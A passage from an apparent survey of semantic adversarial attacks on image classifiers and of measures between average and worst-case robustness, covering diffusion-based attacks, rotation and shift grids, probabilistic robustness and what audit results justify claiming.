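Here $\beta$ is the share of points that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong, $m$ measures how well the classifier separates the clouds, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed change to any pixel. Suppose $m=3$, $\sigma=1$ and $c\epsilon=0.5$. The upper bound on $\beta$ is then about 14% for two dimensions and 61% for four. Each extra dimension weakens the guarantee, but an attack may not reach the bound. The calculation also doesn't give precise results for deep networks or face editors.

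### From face editors to diffusion models

Diffusion models make more realistic high-resolution pictures than the earlier editors, but they are harder to search because the picture is still mostly noise in the early denoising steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, identifies DiffAttack as the first attack to use a diffusion model. DiffAttack runs the denoising process in reverse to find a latent code that reproduces a photograph, then uses the classifier's gradient to change that code. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (2023) applied diffusion models to semantic attacks.

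Later methods differ in where they apply the gradient. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) contrasts attacks that calculate gradients through the full denoising process with attacks that alter the intermediate latent during denoising. The altered latents may not correspond to an attribute we can name. In *SemDiff*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such attacks mainly add visible local disturbances, and therefore search over the weights of named attributes.

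SemDiff starts from random noise, so it attacks a newly generated picture instead of a supplied photograph. For each attribute, a small network learns how to shift the diffusion model's deepest internal features. CLIP guides this training by comparing the change in the picture with the change between two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face". The training also rewards shifts that push the target classifier towards the wrong label. SemDiff then adjusts the attribute weights $w$ at the early denoising steps to minimise

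$$L_f(y_{\text{target}})+\lambda_1L_g(y_{\text{source}})+\lambda_2\sum|w|.$$

The first term pushes the target classifier $f$ toward the wrong label, the next pushes an auxiliary classifier $g$ toward the original label, and the last keeps the attribute changes small. At each step, both classifiers take the diffusion model's estimate of the finished picture as input. When Dai and colleagues used the noisy intermediate picture instead, the attack's success rate on a gender task fell from 100% to 65.7%.

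They generated 1,000 pictures for each attack. In the gender task, the attack used the attributes smiling, youth, tanned skin, strong jawline and bushy eyebrows to make pictures of women that the classifier would label as men. It succeeded every time against two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT. On three other tasks, with animals, churches and general ImageNet photographs, the success rate ranged from 94.6% to 98.5%.

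Two other diffusion attacks also reached 100% on the gender task, so SemDiff's claimed advantage there is picture quality. One measure is FID, which compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. Against ResNet-50, SemDiff scored 27.60, while the other two scored 28.33 and 28.81. But on churches, with ViT as the target, both had a better FID than SemDiff.

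JPEG compression removes fine detail, so it gives some indication of how much an attack's edits rely on that detail. In the ImageNet test with ResNet-50, compression cut SemDiff's success rate from 98.8% to 71.3%, and that of AdvDiff, a rival attack, from 99.1% to 50.1%. SemDiff's smaller drop is consistent with larger visual changes, but a substantial part of its effect still depended on detail that compression removed or altered.

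SemDiff's success does not come from the named attributes alone. Dai and colleagues repeated the gender attack with attribute networks trained only to follow the descriptions, without the reward for fooling the classifier. Success fell from 100% to 76.6%, and the average attribute weight rose from 0.174 to 0.414. With "strong jawline" as the only attribute, success was 99.2% with the reward and 45.6% without it, so training against the classifier added something to the edit that the attribute's name does not describe.

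### Searching with one bit of feedback

Many deployed systems reveal only a decision, such as "accept" or "reject". *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) presents an attack for these systems, AdvDiffEdit, which needs neither gradients nor scores.

AdvDiffEdit adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph's latent code and tries up to 50 random noise patterns. Full denoising would be slow, so it makes a quick estimate of each finished picture and checks whether the classifier's label has changed. It takes the first pattern that changes the label and makes small random adjustments to it, keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original while keeping the changed label. It then denoises fully and checks again. If full denoising restores the original label, the search continues from the new picture with less noise. If no pattern changes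 the label, it tries more noise.

AdvDiffEdit succeeded against ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using roughly 1,000 queries per image. Boundary Attack, an older decision-only method that changes pixels directly, succeeded on 93.0% with 20,000 queries. As a set, AdvDiffEdit's pictures resembled real photographs more closely, with an FID of 68.2 against 126.0 for Boundary Attack. However, they differed more from their originals, with an LPIPS score (a measure of perceptual difference) of 0.144 against 0.052.

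The attack succeeded more often when it had more freedom to stray. In a test without the adjustment stage, its success rate was 5.6% when the noise strength was limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose to 35.5%, 75.4% and 97.3% at limits of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Wang and Cullina stopped at 0.6 to avoid changing the meaning too much.

Wang and Cullina present AdvDiffEdit as a tool for auditing robustness, but its success rate comes from a search rather than an average over fixed edits. The method also doesn't search over a named attribute, so a flipped label shows that some nearby picture changes the classifier's decision, but not whether colour, texture, background or something else caused the change.

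### Did the correct label survive?

A changed prediction is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. The definition in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires most people to give the original and edited pictures the same label, while the classifier labels the original correctly and the edited picture differently. People must also rate the edited picture as looking hardly more modified than the original. This last condition matters more to an attacker who wants to hide the edit than to someone who openly wears glasses.

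Searching over many edits makes the editor's mistakes more harmful. Suppose 2% of edits change the correct label. An audit that makes one edit per photograph will contain about 2% invalid pairs. If a search tries ten independent edits per photograph, the chance that at least one is invalid is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18%. A perfect classifier would change its answer on every invalid edit, so the search would wrongly record up to 18% success.

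Stronger edits add to this risk. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) notes that the directions diffusion editors use for different attributes often overlap. If a nose-shape direction also slightly changes apparent gender, a stronger edit will change both more. The Fader searches by Joshi and colleagues could use settings from −3 to 3, although Fader editors learn from photographs annotated only for whether an attribute is present. Even an edit that makes exactly the requested change to a moustache, eyebrows or nose shape can affect whether people see a man or a woman.

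Joshi and colleagues relied on the editor to keep the pictures natural and did not test whether people still saw the original gender. Fazlija and colleagues list the Joshi study among those that did not evaluate image quality. The 86% success rate for nose shape therefore counts any change from the original label as a success, even though some of the new answers may have been reasonable.

SemDiff's auxiliary classifier offers some protection, but it isn't an independent check. The search adjusts the picture until the auxiliary classifier gives the desired answer, so it can fool that classifier too. The animal task was to edit pictures of dogs so that the target would label them as cats, using attributes that included cat-like fur, a short cat-like snout and pointed cat-like ears. At some point a person might reasonably call the result a cat. FID cannot detect this problem, because a realistic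 picture of a cat can score well even if it was supposed to remain a dog. Wang and Cullina likewise report picture-quality scores but no human check of the labels.

To test whether an edit changes an image's correct label, a human study needs to ask about the label. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people whether images looked modified. The images came from six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, and none of the six met their standard for imperceptible changes. This result doesn't show whether the labels changed, because a picture can look edited while its correct label remains obvious.

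*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of ways to stop AI cheating on exercises, provides a more suitable test of meaning. It made adversarial changes to pictures of questions and showed annotators each altered picture beside its original, in random order and without telling them which was which. Excluding "unsure" responses, annotators judged that both pictures contained the same answerable content 97.8% of the time. Researchers could check a semantic attack's successful edits in the same way, by asking annotators for the class label and counting an edit as a success only if the label stayed the same. Checking a random sample of all edits instead would miss the search's tendency to select invalid ones.

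### Could a real attacker make the edit?

An attacker who uploads a file can submit the edited picture directly, but one standing in front of a camera has to reproduce the change physically. They can wear glasses or makeup or dye their hair, but they cannot change the shape of their nose or become 20 years younger. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharif and colleagues, who used a generative network to design glasses that fooled a face-recognition system. Joshi and colleagues' own experiments edited digital pictures, so they do not show that a physical pair of glasses would work under different lighting or from another angle. SemDiff generates the faces it attacks, so its results do not show that a particular person could evade recognition.

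Limited access to the classifier can also hinder an attack. The gradient attacks need its weights, while AdvDiffEdit needs about 1,000 queries per picture, enough for a service to notice or block. An attacker can sometimes avoid both requirements by searching against a substitute model and submitting only the finished picture. Wang and Cullina tested this by running three other classifiers on pictures they had made against ResNet-50. The pictures fooled those classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 8.2% for Boundary Attack.

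## How far apart can the average and the worst case be on one model?

With a fixed list of edits, the mean flip rate limits the worst-case flip rate, but the limit is loose when the list is long. If an editor offers 775 equally likely edits and the mean flip rate is 0.13%, the worst-case rate could be anything from 0.13% to 100%. To find out where a classifier falls in that range, researchers have to try every edit on every image.

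### The range that arithmetic allows

Suppose there are $K$ equally likely edits, and let $p(x)$ be the share of them that flip the label of image $x$. The mean flip rate $M$ is the average of $p(x)$ over all images, and the worst-case flip rate $W$ is the share of images with $p(x)>0$. An image that flips at least once has a $p(x)$ of at least $1/K$, so for every image

$$p(x)\;\le\;\mathbf{1}\{p(x)>0\}\;\le\;K\,p(x).$$

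Averaging over the images gives

$$M\;\le\;W\;\le\;\min(1,\,KM).$$

The two rates are equal if every vulnerable image flips under all $K$ edits. $W$ reaches $KM$ if every vulnerable image flips under exactly one edit, as with model B in the hair-colour example. In general, $M$ equals $W$ multiplied by the average share of edits that flip a vulnerable image. If 60% of images are vulnerable and each of them flips under a quarter of the edits, the mean flip rate is 15%.

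Knowing the flip rate for each edit narrows the range. The worst-case rate is at least the rate for the most damaging edit and at most the sum of all the rates, $KM$. If three backgrounds flip 5%, 10% and 15% of the images, the mean is 10% and the worst case is between 15% and 30%.

If some edits are rarer than others, the factor $K$ becomes $1/q_{\min}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest edit. For continuous settings, such as the strength of an edit, the only upper limit is 100%, because the flips can occupy an arbitrarily small part of the range.

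### An experiment that tried every edit

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted pictures, which are edits simple enough to test exhaustively. An object's angle and position are nameable attributes, and geometry can change them without a generative model, which might accidentally add an unrelated feature such as a beard. The team allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. Combining 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts gave 775 edits per picture.

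The classifiers were trained in the ordinary way and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The table gives accuracy, so lower numbers mean more errors.

| Edits | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random edit | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten random edits | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
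| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of all 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

These accuracies also include pictures that the classifier got wrong before any edit. The grid contains the unedited picture, so any picture the classifier gets right across the whole grid was also right at the start. Among pictures that were initially right, the worst-case flip rate is therefore 59% on ImageNet, 74% on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

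The gap is widest on MNIST. One random edit lowers the digit classifier's accuracy by only 5 points, but an attacker who can choose among the 775 edits makes it fail on three digits out of four. From the random edits alone, an auditor might reasonably conclude that angle and position have little influence on the classifier.

On MNIST, with the 31 rotations alone, the error rate was 4.3% for a random edit and 29.0% for the worst one. Combining the rotations with shifts raised the random-edit rate only to 5.8% but the worst-case rate to 74.0%. The model classified many digits correctly under every rotation and every shift separately but misclassified them under some combination.

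Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, but this missing content isn't the main cause of the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view, accuracy under the full grid was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated some of their tests on a finer grid, with 7,500 edits per picture instead of 775, and found only slightly lower accuracy. The coarser grid is therefore a good approximation to the true worst case. The gap between the average and the worst case does depend on the network and its training. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept 9.52% accuracy under the 775 edits, compared with 2.80% for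 the one that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

### Why the gradient search failed

The gradient search started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps. On ImageNet, it left accuracy at 63.12%, almost the same as after one random edit. On CIFAR-10, it caused slightly fewer errors than one random edit. Ten random tries caused more errors than the gradient search on all three datasets.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures at each combination of rotation and sideways shift. The surfaces had many low peaks where the search could stall. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction. For a single ImageNet picture, the angles that fooled the classifier often fell into separate ranges, with angles it classified correctly in between.

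Gradient attacks that change individual pixels rarely have this problem. Earlier experiments found that these attacks tend to reach peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one the search stops at. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low peaks are a bigger obstacle when the attack has only a few parameters to adjust. Attribute edits often have few parameters too. With one of their two editors, Joshi and colleagues' gradient search also did worse than random tries.

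A failed search can make a vulnerable classifier look safe. Engstrom and colleagues trained another ImageNet classifier on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 65.96% on unedited pictures and 66.05% after the gradient search, but the full grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

### Are all images equally fragile?

Suppose that every ImageNet picture had the same 63.39% chance of a correct label after a random edit. The share that survived ten random edits would then be

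$$0.6339^{10}\approx 1.0\%.$$

The measured share was 47.83%. The same calculation predicts 0.7% on CIFAR-10, where the measured share was 20.13%, and 55% on MNIST, where it was 73.32%. The errors are therefore concentrated in some of the pictures.

An image that fails under a share $p$ of the edits survives ten random tries with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. For a given average $p$, the expected share of images that survive is smallest when $p$ is the same for every image. It is largest when some images fail under every edit and the rest under none, because ten tries then find no more failures than one. For the ImageNet classifier, this share can range from 1.0% to 63.4%, and the measured 47.83% is much closer to the top.

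Some of this concentration comes from pictures the classifier got wrong even without an edit. If the 24.04% it got wrong at the start are wrong under every edit, the others must have an average chance of 83.5% of being classified correctly after an edit to bring the overall accuracy to 63.39%. If they all had that same chance, 12.4% of all pictures would be classified correctly in all ten tries. The measured figure is almost four times as high, so the pictures it got right at the start also differ greatly in how easily an edit causes an error.

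About 16% of the ImageNet pictures were classified correctly under all ten random edits but misclassified under at least one of the 775 in the grid. These pictures account for the difference between the worst-of-ten and worst-of-775 results. It would explain the difference if only a few of the edits cause errors on these pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues also counted how many edits in the grid made the classifier fail on each picture. Most pictures that it originally got right failed under only a few, but a significant minority failed under 20% or more. On MNIST, about 10% of the digits failed under at least 20% of the edits, while 74% failed under at least one.

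An auditor can check whether flips are concentrated in a few photographs without testing a full grid, by making two independent random edits to each photograph. If every photograph has a 10% chance of flipping on each edit, 1% should flip both times. If a tenth of the photographs always flip and the others never do, 10% will flip both times. The mean flip rate is 10% in either case, but in the second the auditor should find out what the fragile photographs have in common.

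### Training can change one number much more than the other

A common way to make a classifier less sensitive to rotations and shifts is *data augmentation*, which applies a random edit to each picture during training. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with *worst-of-ten training*, which tries ten random edits on each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Worst-of-ten training takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

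| Dataset | Training | No edit | One random edit | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

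On CIFAR-10, augmentation greatly improved accuracy under both a random edit and the worst edit. Worst-of-ten training then added 1.4 points under a random edit and 10.3 points under the worst edit. An audit based on random edits would rate the two classifiers as nearly equal, although the one given worst-of-ten training is considerably harder to attack.

Higher average accuracy under edits is weak evidence of higher worst-case accuracy. On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under a random edit by 5.2 points but under the worst edit by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unedited pictures by 10 points. Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy by 9.8 points under a random edit and 21.3 under the worst edit, without lowering accuracy on unedited pictures.

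Training can improve the worst case without searching for bad edits. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs to a picture and its edited version. On CIFAR-10, training on random edits with the penalty gave 73.50% accuracy under the full grid, compared with 71.17% for worst-of-ten training without it. Worst-of-ten training with the penalty gave 77.47%. Both versions with the penalty were slightly less accurate on unedited pictures, at 89.33% and 90.41%, compared with 91.76% without it.

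Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that uses the gap between the average and the worst case. The classifier labels several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input picture, then gives the most common label. If most edits are harmless, the correct label should usually win the vote even when an attacker has chosen the starting angle. Together with worst-of-ten training, voting raised accuracy under the full grid to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Without robust training, voting can lower accuracy, as it did for the ordinary MNIST classifier, which fell from 26.02% to 18.80% under the grid.

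Training a classifier to resist one kind of edit doesn't necessarily protect it against another. A digit classifier trained to resist small pixel changes was correct on 1.20% of digits under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary classifier. Anyone who reports a worst-case rate therefore has to say which edits it covers.

### Changing the background

Generative editors can change far more than angle and position, but there are then too many possible edits to try them all. For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made eleven edited versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs, changing the background or the animal's size, position or direction. A diffusion model changes the background by redrawing the picture while the program repeatedly pastes the original animal back into place.

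They compared ordinary background changes with an adversarial one. The ordinary changes made the background's texture simpler or more complex, or replaced the background with one from a randomly chosen photograph. For the adversarial change, the diffusion model was guided to redraw the background so that a classifier's loss rose. For a null edit, the model redrew the background without that guidance. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four classifiers lost.

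| Classifier | Accuracy before editing | Null edit | Simpler | More complex | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 29.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.85% | 1.07 | 7.10 | 10.71 | 15.64 | 34.88 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42% | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 6.04 | 16.49 |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 80.01% | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 20.09 | 36.14 |

For all four classifiers, the adversarial background did roughly two to three times as much damage as a random one. The null edit had a much smaller effect, so artifacts from the diffusion model explain little of the loss. The ranking of the classifiers depended on the edit. EfficientNet-B0 did better than ResNet-50 with complex backgrounds but worse with adversarial ones.

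The adversarial column gives results for a transfer attack, not the true worst case for any of these classifiers. Li and colleagues guided the search with one fixed classifier that came with the diffusion software, produced one finished background per photograph, and tested every model on the same pictures. A search aimed at ResNet-50 itself would probably find more errors.

The adversarial search may not have found more errors than an attacker could cause with the three ordinary backgrounds. ResNet-50's error rates on these were 14.6%, 20.7% and 20.7%. By the limits derived earlier, an attacker who could pick the most damaging of the three for each photograph would cause errors on between 20.7% and 55.9% of the photographs. The adversarial backgrounds caused errors on 37.2%, within that range. To settle the question, researchers would have to count the photographs that fail under at least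 one of the three ordinary backgrounds.

An unusual background can lower accuracy as much as one found by search. Li and colleagues also put the animals in front of leopard print, checks, stripes and a pattern of eight diagrams. Accuracy fell by as much as 35.52 points, even though these patterns had not been optimised against a classifier. An audit that included many of them in its distribution $Q$ would report a much larger average effect of background than one that used backgrounds from ordinary photographs.

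The size and position tests show why the starting picture matters. Moving the animal to a random position lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.46 points, but the team had first shrunk the animal to 5% of the picture to make room for the move. Shrinking alone lowered accuracy by 21.26 points, so changing the position added only about 5 points to the drop.

### Allowing a small share of bad edits

Several measures fall between the mean and the worst case. For each image, Han and colleagues calculate the probability that its predicted label stays the same under a random change.

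Their experiments used random noise spread over all the pixels, and it took about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to get a stable estimate. For 50 images, this took 20 minutes on a graphics processor. They reduced it to six seconds by approximating the classifier near each image with a linear function. For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\lVert u\rVert}\right),$$

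where $c$ is the predicted class's lead over the other class, $u$ is the rate at which that lead changes with each pixel, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image is safer if its lead is large compared with the change that noise typically causes.

An auditor testing ten hair colours doesn't need this shortcut, because counting the flips is easy. The shortcut could save time with an editor that has many continuous settings, but only if the classifier responds to them almost linearly. The uneven loss surfaces for rotations suggest that it may not do so for large edits.

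Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn the per-image probability into a pass mark. They choose a tolerance $\rho$, such as 1%, and count an image as robust if the classifier labels it correctly under at least a share $1-\rho$ of random changes. Applied to attribute edits, their score is

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{a\sim Q}\big(\hat y(G(x,a))=y\big)\ge 1-\rho\,\Big].$$

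With a finite list of edits and a tolerance of $\rho=0$, this is accuracy under the worst edit. With a higher tolerance, rare failures don't count. In the rotation test on MNIST, about 90% of the digits that the model classified correctly before any edit failed under less than a fifth of the edits, so they would pass with a tolerance of 20%. Only 26% pass with no tolerance.

Robey and colleagues measured all of these quantities for the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 255. They also trained a classifier to meet the tolerance by focusing its training on the worst few per cent of random changes to each image.

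| Training | No change | Average over random changes | Images correct under at least 99% of random changes | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against gradient attacks | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| With a tolerance | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

For 79% of images, the ordinary classifier gave the right label under at least 99% of random changes, but under attack it was correct on only 1.25% of images. Harmful changes are therefore rare for most images, yet a gradient search almost always finds one. This search could adjust thousands of pixel values at once, whereas the search that failed on rotations had only three parameters.

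The best training method depends on which column matters to the user. Training with a tolerance gave the best results for random changes, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but did not protect the classifier against the attack. Training against attacks gave by far the best result in the last column but lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points. Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem with many dimensions, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness almost disappears for any tolerance above zero but remains when the tolerance is zero.

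The result can change abruptly with the tolerance. If every image flips under exactly one hair colour in ten, as in model B, all of them pass at 10% and none at 5%. Testing at a small tolerance also takes many edits per image. If an auditor makes 100 random edits and allows one error, an image with a true failure rate of 2% will pass about 40% of the time. It is therefore better to report the score at several tolerances, as Robey and colleagues did, and to say how many edits it is based on.

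### A sliding scale from the mean to the maximum

Instead of setting a pass mark, auditors can give more weight to bad edits. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed using the $q$-norm of the loss over edits:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[L(f(G(x,a)),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$, this is the average loss. As $q$ increases, the largest losses dominate and the value approaches the maximum loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an image that fails under one of 775 edits scores 0.001 at $q=1$, 0.51 at $q=10$ and 0.94 at $q=100$.

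When $q$ is high, the result is hard to estimate from random edits because it depends mostly on rare edits that the sample may miss. Rice and colleagues therefore used path sampling, which starts with ordinary random edits, gradually shifts towards edits with higher losses, and takes the geometric mean of all the losses along the way.

The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with mirror flips, small rotations, changes of scale and crops. For an ordinary classifier, path sampling gave estimates of 0.44 at $q=1$, 2.45 at $q=10$ and 4.89 at $q=1{,}000$. With the same number of samples, plain random sampling gave only 3.87 at $q=1{,}000$. The highest loss the search found for each picture averaged 5.63. Augmentation reduced the average loss to 0.19 and the highest loss to 2.02, so both fell by a similar proportion in this test.

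Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning. A tolerance of 1% means that up to 1% of edits may fail, but an auditor has no comparable way to choose between $q=10$ and $q=100$. The norm is more useful as a curve over $q$ than as a single score, because the curve shows how quickly the loss rises as rare edits get more weight.

### When nobody knows how common each edit is

The mean, the tolerance score and the $q$-norm all depend on the distribution $Q$, which an auditor often has to guess. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace this guess with a set of possible distributions and report the lowest probability of a correct label under any of them. They prove that this value lies between worst-case robustness and the average under any distribution in the set.

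How close this measure comes to the worst case depends on which distributions the set contains. If each image can have its own distribution, with no other restrictions, the worst distribution for each image puts all the weight on one bad edit, and the measure equals the worst case. If all images must share a distribution, the worst one puts all the weight on the single edit that causes the most errors overall. For model B, where each colour flips ten faces in a hundred, the shared version gives a flip rate of 10%, although the worst-case rate is 100%. The shared version is often more relevant to a fairness audit, because it describes what would happen if one hair colour became very common.

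Wang and colleagues tested their measure with pixel noise, not attribute edits. They trained a small neural network to learn a mixture of noise patterns that caused many errors, then tested the classifier on new images with fresh noise drawn from that mixture. For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 on the 255-point scale, 97.21% of initially correct answers stayed correct under uniform random noise, 76.29% under the learned noise, and none under the strongest attack. All the classifiers in the study belong to the ResNet and VGG families, whose designs are about a decade old, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in current vision models.

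The learned noise is also not necessarily the most damaging noise in the set. Wang and colleagues prove that letting the distribution vary with the image can only lower the true minimum. In their experiments, 84.17% of answers survived noise tailored to each image, but only 73.25% survived noise from a distribution shared by all images. The search for per-image noise must therefore have missed more damaging distributions. The measure is meant to be a cautious estimate of robustness, but it overstates robustness when the search misses the most damaging noise.

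## What does each result allow one to claim?

Suppose a researcher adds glasses to a photograph of a smiling woman, and the classifier changes its answer to "not smiling". This shows that the prediction depends on the edit. If the woman is still visibly smiling, it also shows that the classifier is vulnerable. But one photograph is almost no evidence that glasses matter in general, or that anyone could fool the classifier by wearing them, and each of these two claims needs separate evidence.

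| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local dependence | This prediction changes under this edit | The classifier's output on the edited picture and on a null edit of the same photograph |
| Reliance | The attribute drives predictions across a population | A representative sample of photographs, edits chosen without looking at the output, and an estimate with its margin of error |
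| Vulnerability | Some allowed edit makes the classifier err | One allowed edit that the classifier gets wrong, with people confirming the correct label |
| Exploitability | An adversary can cause the error in practice | A successful attempt with only the access, tries and physical changes that the adversary would have |

Reliance and vulnerability can each occur without the other. If glasses lower every smiling person's score from 0.95 to 0.65, the classifier relies on glasses, but they cause no errors. A classifier is vulnerable but hardly relies on glasses if their only effect is to change the label of one face in 10,000. Any claim about glasses also needs evidence that the edit changed the glasses and nothing else that affects the output.

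### From an audit to vulnerability

If the classifier was right before the edit, one valid flip in an audit proves vulnerability for that photograph, even though the auditor wasn't looking for errors. If the classifier was wrong before the edit and right afterwards, the flip still proves local dependence, but the edit corrected an error.

An audit that finds no label flips can also put an upper limit on the worst-case flip rate, if the list of edits is short. Suppose an auditor makes one random edit to each of 1,000 photographs and no label changes. If the true mean flip rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.997^{1000}\approx 0.05$, so 0.3% is a reasonable upper limit on the mean. With $K$ equally likely edits, the worst-case flip rate is at most $K$ times the mean. For ten hair colours, that is at most about 3%. For the 775 rotations and shifts in the experiments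 by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, the same audit would give no useful limit, because the bound would exceed 100%.

### From an attack to reliance

A successful attack proves local dependence for the picture it produced. Showing reliance also requires knowing how common such edits are. If the attacked photographs are a representative sample and the $K$ edits are equally likely, the mean flip rate is at least the attack success rate divided by $K$. For example, if an attack can flip the prediction for every face by choosing among ten equally likely hair colours, the mean flip rate is at least 10%. But if only green hair causes flips and one person in 1,000 has it, an audit that weights colours by frequency will find a rate of about 0.1%, even though the attack always succeeds.

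### What a failed attack rules out

A failed attack proves robustness only if it covered every allowed edit. A gradient search can stall before it reaches an edit that causes an error, as it did with rotated images, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

If 300 independent random edits leave a photograph's label unchanged, edits that change the label probably make up less than about 1% of the allowed range. If they made up 1%, all 300 tries would miss them only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. This limits the average flip rate for that photograph, but a determined attacker might still find one of the rare edits that change its label.

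### An effect that averages to zero

Suppose glasses raise the smile score by 0.3 on half the faces and lower it by 0.3 on the other half. The signed mean change is

$$\tfrac12(0.3)+\tfrac12(-0.3)=0,$$

although the glasses moved every score by almost a third of the scale. The mean absolute change is 0.3.

The flip rate reveals the effect only when scores cross the decision threshold. If the rising scores start at 0.40 and the falling ones at 0.60, they end at 0.70 and 0.30, and every label changes. The net shift in labels is still zero, because equal numbers change in each direction. If the scores start at 0.10 and 0.90 instead, they end at 0.40 and 0.60, and no label changes. An auditor could therefore find that the signed mean and the flip rate are both zero, even though the classifier responds strongly to glasses on every face.

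If the signed mean is zero, an auditor can correctly claim that the classifier does not favour people with glasses overall in this population. When there is no obvious way to group the faces, the auditor can plot the individual changes to see whether opposite effects are cancelling. The glasses would produce two clusters, at +0.3 and −0.3, while null edits should produce one near zero.

Attribute changes can also cancel when a search raises some pictures' scores and lowers others. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) change a picture until the classifier's answer changes, then estimate how much each named attribute changed. Their search raises low scores and lowers high ones, so it may add an attribute to some pictures and remove it from others. To prevent cancellation, they either take absolute values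 or reverse the sign for pictures whose scores the search lowered. With the glasses classifier, the changes would still cancel after reversing the sign, because a search would have to add glasses to half the faces and remove them from the other half to raise the score.

### Two attributes that matter only together

Let $a$ be the strength of an edit that adds glasses and $b$ the strength of one that adds a hat, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that for a smiling face with neither, the score is

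$$f=0.9-0.7ab.$$

Adding only glasses or only a hat leaves the score at 0.9, but adding both at full strength lowers it to 0.2. An audit that adds one attribute at a time to bare faces will find no effect of either, whether it measures signed changes, absolute changes or flips. If 2% of the people already wear hats, adding glasses will flip 2% of the labels, and an auditor might easily mistake these flips for errors made by the image editor.

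An audit can find this interaction if it varies both attributes together. With $a$ and $b$ drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average change is −0.175 and about 11% of the settings flip the label. It is hard to know which attributes to combine, because twenty attributes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A search can find a harmful combination without testing them all.

A gradient search can also miss the label flip. The slope of the score is $-0.7b$ with respect to glasses and $-0.7a$ with respect to the hat, so both slopes are zero on the unedited face, and a search that starts there will not move. If it starts at $a=b=0.1$, both slopes are −0.07, and the search can increase both attributes until the label flips, for instance at $a=b=0.76$.

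Suppose the search also changed the hair colour. The researcher can then return each attribute to its original setting, one at a time. If removing either the glasses or the hat restores the answer "smiling", but restoring the hair colour makes no difference, then the flip on this face required both the glasses and the hat but not the new hair colour. To find out whether the pair matters across a population, the researcher has to add both to a fresh sample of faces.

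This can happen with real classifiers. In the rotation experiments, the classifier labeled many handwritten digits correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone, but mislabeled each of them under at least one combination of the two.

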